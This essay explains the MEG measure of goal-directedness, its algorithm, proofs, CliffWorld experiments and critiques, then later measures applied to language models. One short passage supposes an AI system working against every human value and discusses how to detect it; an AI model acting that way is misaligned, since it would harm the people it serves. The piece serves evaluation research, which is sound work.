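The paper's first example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8, which beats an even-chance prediction by 0.28 bits on average. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make these figures 0.19 and 0.69.)

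### Computing MEG

MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for *Markov decision processes*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. It has three steps:

1. Choose a value of β and work backwards from the final decision. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus a softened maximum of the values available at the next step, (1/β) log Σ e^(β × value). The probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × value).
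2. Compare the expected utility of the resulting policy with that of the policy being judged.
3. Raise β if the judged policy does better and lower it if it does worse. Repeat until the two are equal.

Step 3 works because the difference between the two expected utilities equals the rate at which the prediction improves as β rises. Prediction quality has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For an optimal policy the best β is infinite, but MEG is still finite and the algorithm approaches it.

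This rule has a consequence that the paper doesn't draw. When β is zero, the prediction is exactly as good as the baseline, whatever the policy. As β changes, the improvement depends on the policy only through its expected utility. So for a known utility function in a Markov decision process, two policies with the same expected utility always have the same MEG. It is the amount of randomness a policy has to give up to do that well. We can therefore compare MEG directly with regret and rank on the commuter's problem:

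| Policy | Regret | Policy score (bits) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always take the bus | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Toss a coin | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always walk | 2 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Defy the forecast | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Following the forecast has an MEG of 1 bit because the commuter makes one choice between two actions each morning. Its policy score is 2 bits because a policy includes a choice for each of the two forecasts. MEG counts only the decisions that arise under a policy, so we can estimate MEG, but not the policy score, from a record of behaviour.

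Rank and MEG also differ on the coin toss, which does not seem to pursue a goal. Its MEG is zero, but it scores 1 bit when ranked against the four fixed policies, as much as always taking the bus.

MEG also depends on how much utility is at stake. In the earlier choice among 1,024 options, the second-best option scored 9 bits whether it was worth 0.99 or 0.01. Its MEG is 8.91 bits if it is worth 0.99 and 0.02 bits if it is worth 0.01. The second value is so low because a policy could average 0.01 by choosing the best option about one time in a hundred and otherwise acting at random.

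Over many independent repetitions, MEG comes close to a rank. A mouse that moves at random has about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of going towards the cheese at least 80 times in 100, which gives an outcome score of 30.7 bits. For a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, MEG over 100 decisions is 27.8 bits. For 800 successes in 1,000, the outcome score is about 283 bits and MEG is about 278 bits.

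### Consistently bad policies

The last row of the table shows the worst policy, defying the forecast. Its policy score is 0 because every rival does at least as well, but its MEG is as high as that of the best policy. A large negative β predicts its choices perfectly, since always doing the worst thing is as predictable from the goal as always doing the best.

MacDermott and colleagues knew that MEG can be high for a policy that does as badly as possible. They argue that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that the worst possible performance is no more likely to be an accident than the best. Someone who disagrees can make MEG negative whenever a policy does worse than random, and defying the forecast would then score −1 bit.

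Which version is better depends on what we want to know. An AI system that worked against every human value would be strongly directed by those values, and a measure that gave it zero would miss this. A policy score can detect such a system only if we reverse the utility function first. But unsigned MEG doesn't show whether the commuter wants to stay dry or get soaked, so we have to check the sign of β and treat a negative one as pursuit of the opposite goal.

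### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

MEG is never negative, because the completely random policy is always among the available predictions. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Shifting or rescaling the utility function, or reversing its sign, does not change MEG.

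If an agent's decisions can't affect the utility, MEG is zero. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the completely random one, which predicts no better than the baseline. The policy score is also zero, because every policy ties.

Another result is that an agent that can influence next week only through tomorrow's state is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. To prove this, we give each possible state of tomorrow a utility equal to the average utility it leads to next week. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction based on the distant goal can also be made from the nearer one. We therefore don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a long-term goal.

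When we don't know the utility function, we can choose a class of candidates and take the highest MEG that any of them gives. But if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every policy that never randomizes gets the maximum MEG, because some utility function rewards copying that policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing which variables the utility can depend on and leaving the actions out. For example, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be informative. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative, which is the approach ADAM takes.

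Choosing variables is easier in practice than measuring complexity, but it requires some idea of what the agent might care about. If we leave out a variable the agent cares about, MEG may be misleadingly low.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. The reward is 10 for the goal square, −10 for each cliff square and −1 for every other square. For the version of MEG with an unknown utility function, they represented the candidate utility functions with a small neural network, which the algorithm adjusted along with β.

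In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but took a random action with probability ε:

| ε | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both versions fell towards zero as the agent's actions became more random. The known-utility figures are surprisingly low even for an agent that acts at random only one time in ten, plausibly because a few random steps near a cliff greatly reduce utility. MEG with a known utility function depends only on expected utility, so it gives similar scores to an agent with a few disastrous slips and one that was careless throughout.

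The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four:

| Squares in the goal | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Every policy in this table has zero regret. MEG falls by half between one square and four because more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. A rank behaves the same way. The paper describes the known-utility figure as decreasing when the task gets easier, but the figure rises slightly from three squares to four.

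With an unknown utility function, MEG stays high throughout. The agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the real one. With four squares, the narrower goal scores 16.5 nats (about 24 bits) higher. Even if we subtracted the length of each goal's description from its score, as ADAM does, the narrower goal would still score higher unless its description were about 24 bits longer.

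With one square, the unknown-utility figure is lower than the known-utility one. If the network can represent the true reward, the best of many utility functions should predict at least as well as that reward, but the search can stop at a local optimum, so the algorithm gives a lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems and that it requires being able to run different policies in the environment.

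### Ties, accidents and ambiguous goals

One reader of the paper objected that an optimal policy gets the maximum MEG only if no other policy is equally good. A co-author replied that the measure should work this way, because following the only optimal policy is strong evidence of a goal, while following one of many is more likely to be an accident. If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal, and nobody would want to give them all the highest score. The policy score treats ties the same way. If half of 1,024 options are equally good and the rest are worse, choosing one of the best earns 1 bit under both measures.

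The reader also asked whether MEG rises smoothly as a policy approaches the optimum. The co-author recalled that MEG rises with expected utility for policies better than random and falls as expected utility rises for policies worse than random, but hadn't written out a proof. For Markov decision processes, this follows from the argument above that MEG depends only on expected utility. MEG is zero for the random policy, and the further a policy's expected utility is from the random policy's, in either direction, the less random the policy can be.

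Another objection was that MEG may count accidental success as goal-directedness. A rock might happen to be the right size to seal a bottle, but it wouldn't adapt if the opening were wider. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that occur, and a false goal may predict well in those situations but badly in others. The researchers suggest measuring MEG again after deliberately changing the environment.

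Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize MEG more broadly. They imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese, where wandering at random works as well as any other search. They accept that MEG is zero here, but argue that zero is also the maximum, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true but not a problem for MEG, because no behaviour is goal-directed towards the cheese. In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on how we model the situation, but if every route has the same utility, the formula gives zero.

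Their point about how specifically we describe a goal is stronger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and much of the player's behaviour fits both goals. This problem arose in practice in CliffWorld, where the narrower goal predicted the agent's moves better than the goal it was built to pursue.

They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the game-theoretic calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This also affects regret and rank, because both require knowing what a different policy would have achieved, which depends on how the other mouse would have responded. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective quantity.

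### Separating goals from abilities

Later work has mostly used MEG as a point of comparison. Tom Everitt, one of its authors, helped to develop a different measure the following year. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse wanting to achieve a goal with being able to. Their measure is

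GD(π) = (expected utility of π − expected utility of random actions) / (expected utility of the best policy with the same abilities − expected utility of random actions).

A score of 1 means an agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random. The formula rescales regret and measures it against the best policy within the agent's abilities instead of the best policy overall. If the commuter can read the forecast but always takes the bus, she scores (6 − 5.5) / (7 − 5.5), or one third. If the forecast is in a language she can't read, always taking the bus is the best she can do, so she scores 1. Her ordinary regret is 1 unit in both cases.

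To apply the measure, we have to know what the agent can do. Everitt and colleagues estimated this by splitting tasks into parts. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. They first tested how accurately it measured a block when that was its only task, and then simulated how well it would build towers if it measured just as accurately.

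They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that were in use in early 2025, and most scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Low regret and high goal-directedness did not always go together. On a task that required planning and building two towers of equal height, no model was perfect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed close to the level their estimated abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when tested on building alone but no better than the others at the whole task, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the smaller tests. If it doesn't, the estimate of its abilities is too low and its goal-directedness score is too high.

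Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to evaluate goal-directedness. An agent may fail because it lacks ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well while that is useful. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way through grids of different sizes and compared its moves with an optimal policy. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

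In one test, the grid contained a useless key. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Regret counts these detours as losses, just as it does random errors. A measure that searches for the goal might instead show that the model has some attraction to keys. To study how the model chose its moves, Arghal and colleagues trained other networks to read its internal activity. They recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map.
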